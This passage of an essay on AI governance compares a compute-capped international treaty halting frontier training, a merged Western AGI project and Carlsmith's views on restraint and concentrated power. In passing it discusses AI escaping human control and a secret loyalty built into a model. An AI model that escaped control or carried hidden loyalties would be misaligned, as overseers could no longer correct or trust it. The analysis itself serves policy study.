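Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. The reply to Zvi's readers gives about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5 to 10 per cent chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it from seriously weakening before 2040. Even if they adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still thinks every alternative is worse.

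## Treaties and national projects that leave fewer developers

Plan A would use control over chips to bring dozens of companies up to a common ceiling. Governments could instead use that control to let only a few developers, or none, work at the frontier. They might agree on a treaty that stops frontier development everywhere, or one government might merge its country's AI companies into a single project.

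### A treaty that halts frontier training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it can safely resume, possibly decades later. The treaty covers the whole world because a partial halt would not be expected to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also proposed a worldwide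 moratorium.

The 2025 draft sets limits on the number of operations in a training run.

| Operations | Who may carry out the run |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Anyone |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Anyone in a member country who uses approved methods and has the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10²³, to improve a model older than the treaty | Nobody |
| Over 10²⁴ | Nobody, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

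The top limit is about a twentieth of the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Scher and colleagues set it so low because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms keep making small training runs more powerful.

Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years for one of 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Companies could keep selling their existing models.

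The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on faster AI chips. Without that ban, the limits on training would soon lose their effect. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 10²⁶ with today's methods after about four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, this would take about two and a half years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

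Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. This may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but a small group developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

A treaty signed now would probably have to be stricter than the draft. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has an AI that can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must control what people do with existing models as well as limit training. The leading companies were already approaching that point in late 2026.

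### Who could do what during the halt

A ceiling at the leader's level lets followers catch up, but MIRI's treaty would set its ceiling so far below the frontier that no follower could legally reach the frontier by training a new model. In September 2026, six developers were within six months of the best score. If the treaty had taken effect then, those six would probably still have the best models years later, but none could build a better one. With permission, a weaker developer could improve an old open-weight model a little.

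Governments would also have unequal rights. The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A French company would need the consent of inspectors from both countries for a training run that 16 chips could finish in just over a week. Other countries in the treaty could propose changes to it, but only the Council could adopt them.

The vetoes also weaken enforcement against the two most important members. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the whole Council would have to approve it, so China and the US could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to monitor the other through its own spies and through whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers protection and asylum.

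Smaller countries would have no such protection. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. They could respond the same way if a country that never joined tried to build it.

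### How many developers would remain afterwards

If the halt succeeds, it may end with a single developer. Scher and colleagues suggest governments could lift it once researchers have spent several years building a record of solving alignment problems and somebody has set up a cautious AI project under global monitoring. MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), leaves the next step open but mentions a single scientific collaboration modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

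If the halt fails, the number of frontier developers depends on who breaks it. A small country that left openly would lose its chips, so it could not become a frontier developer soon. The US and China each have large data centres on their own territory, which nobody could easily take away. If either left, the other would probably restart development too, leaving two national projects or two groups of companies.

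If the treaty collapsed for everyone, many more developers could reach the frontier. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip performance, about 13,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. Many companies and governments would still have that many chips, because the treaty leaves them in place. The leaders of 2026 might also have lost much of their advantage in know-how, since the treaty would have kept their researchers away from frontier work for years. A race after a long halt could therefore have more developers, with smaller gaps between them, than the race before it.

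The draft does reduce this danger in one respect. The Council could cap annual production of AI chips, and the ban on research would stop new chips from becoming more efficient. The compute overhang would then be far smaller than under Plan A. Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI in the meantime.

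### One Western project

A national project would also reduce the number of developers, but it would try to reach the frontier first instead of stopping everyone. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the West merged all its work on artificial general intelligence.

The most obvious benefit of merging Western companies into one project is that they would stop racing one another. Gan's model suggests that ending this domestic race could matter a great deal. Forethought expects a smaller benefit, because regulation could slow several companies without merging them, and teams inside one project might still compete. A merger would also remove the reasons rival companies have to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

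A merged project would have more compute than any single company, and might build a lead that it could later use for safety. Forethought doubts that the lead would grow, because China might merge its own companies in response. Parrack's figures are more favourable to a merger. If each country pooled all its own compute, the American project would be three times as fast as the Chinese one under his square-root rule, compared with 1.9 times for the leading labs now.

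But this calculation leaves out the bureaucracy of a huge state project, the loss of competing ideas, and anything China might do to hold the project back, such as blockading Taiwan. The lead would help safety only if the project's managers were willing to use it, and they might find it politically harder to stop if the project had been founded to beat China.

The argument about security is just as uncertain. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of having their best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 49 per cent. Merging the companies into one project with the same defences would cut that to 20 per cent, and the project could also call on the government's best security experts. But it would be a more valuable target, and if China tried hard enough to raise the chance of theft to 50 per cent, the merger would have gained nothing. Forethought thinks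 a merger would do more to keep models away from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

### One point of control

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival company would have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty built into the AI. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would become weaker relative to it. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could, and the government would be less able to act as an independent check.

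The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note puts that risk below 10 per cent, so it is more concerned with who controls the AI. MIRI's researchers think the risk is very high on the current path, but they also reject a national project because they expect it to race towards an AI that nobody can control. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates a national project against three alternatives.

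| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, replacing several private companies with a national project reduces the risk of misuse, increases the risks of war and authoritarian rule, and leaves the risk of loss of control unchanged. The ratings are judgments by people who favour a halt, and the low risk ratings for a halt apply only to one that works. They also don't cover what happens after a halt, a limit MIRI acknowledges by listing "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks.

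Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take over frontier AI anyway for national security reasons, and fears that the resulting concentration of power would entrench itself. Forethought does not think merging the companies is inevitable. Governments can work with several private companies through defence contracts, as they do with other weapons technology. Rising costs may reduce the number of companies, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two.

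Forethought suggests limits on the project if a merger happens. The project could do only the main training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models close to its best, which they could adapt and sell. The government could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. These limits would be hard to enforce if the project had far better AI than anyone else, because it would no longer depend on anyone who might object.

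It may be safer to keep several developers and limit the leader. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, this rule would keep rivals who choose to buy within about 15 months of the leader. In a fast intelligence explosion, though, the leader might make 15 months of ordinary progress in only a few weeks, and the rule would have to work at the same speed.

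The pace of progress also affects how much power a single project would have. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could reach a point where it decides the world's future, and this becomes more likely the faster AI improves. A single project that moved slowly would give courts, legislators and other countries more time to restrain it.

### Carlsmith on restraint and concentrated power

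Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint but also worries about where it leads. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), he argues that humanity should at least develop the ability to slow AI down if the danger proves serious. He thinks a few years of delay would probably be worth it if the time were spent making AI safe.

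Cooperation may also need less force than people assume. In Carlsmith's example, a country believes that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction if that country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If it expects the rival to race, it has good reason to race too. But if it expects the rival to go slowly, it would expect racing to raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. Two governments with such beliefs could keep an agreement without anyone dominating them, although a government that didn't believe in the danger would still race.

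Carlsmith sees little danger of concentrated power in ordinary domestic regulation. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and many companies can still compete. An AI regulator could work the same way. Each company would explain in confidence why its next model was safe, and the regulator would approve or reject it without controlling the model or passing the company's secrets to rivals.

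This system breaks down between hostile countries because there is no neutral regulator. If the US had to show an international body how its next model worked, it would expect any Chinese staff to report everything to Beijing, and China would expect the same of American staff. Any secret project could use the stolen methods, so the restraint could not last as long.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a company that wanted to do a training run above 10²² operations would have to disclose all its training code and data to the treaty's technical body, which would pass everything it learned to the US and China. This would reveal little if the run were small and used old methods. But if governments applied the same rule to frontier runs after the halt, the leading developer would have to give away its best ideas.

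Governments could avoid this in several ways, but each has drawbacks. They could share all their methods, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would give up its advantage. They could ban progress without any procedure for resuming it, which Carlsmith thinks would be hard to sustain for decades. They could run one joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. The last two options solve the problem of secrecy by leaving fewer independent developers, which is why Carlsmith expects international restraint to tend towards centralisation. He is most worried about plans in which one country, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then enforces the limits.

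Enforcement adds to the concentration of power. Governments can watch large data centres without watching many people, but making sure that nobody is secretly improving algorithms takes far more intrusive surveillance. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, and concludes that controlling chips alone could probably maintain a pause for at least a few years. A government that wanted a halt of several decades would be under much more pressure to watch individual researchers.

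As safeguards, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and setting an expiry date for their powers. MIRI's draft divides power somewhat, because the US and China can each block the other. But it has no end date, it schedules a review conference only every three years, and the same two governments control inspections, amendments and the budget. An expiry date would make it harder for the two governments to keep their powers forever, but every developer would also know when to be ready to race.

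In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development also carries this risk, and that a slowdown could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. But he adds that power could also become more concentrated during a pause. The outcome depends largely on whether governments use the time to limit their own powers, and they have less reason to do that than to use it for alignment research.

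### The power to choose the number

A body that controls the chips can deliberately keep small firms away from the frontier, whereas compliance costs can do so without anyone intending it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the Council could refuse to let a country buy chipmaking machines, and either of its first members could reject any sizeable training run. The Council could later license one project or ten without much change to the treaty.

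Its members would have reasons to choose a low number. The US and China would enter the halt with the best models, and any newcomer would reduce their advantage and make verification harder. Concern for safety and a wish to stay ahead would both favour refusing a third country, so outsiders could not easily tell which motivated a refusal.

Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which shows how such an arrangement can develop. The treaty took effect in 1970 and recognised five countries as nuclear powers, all of which still have their weapons. It probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, although India, Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired nuclear weapons, and Israel probably already had them. The treaty has limited numbers fairly successfully, but similar success with AI would not be good enough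 for MIRI, which thinks that a single superintelligence in the wrong country could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

The American and Chinese governments would have much the same power under Plan A, since they would track the chips and set the ceiling. Plan A leads to dozens of developers only if both governments keep choosing to let others catch up.
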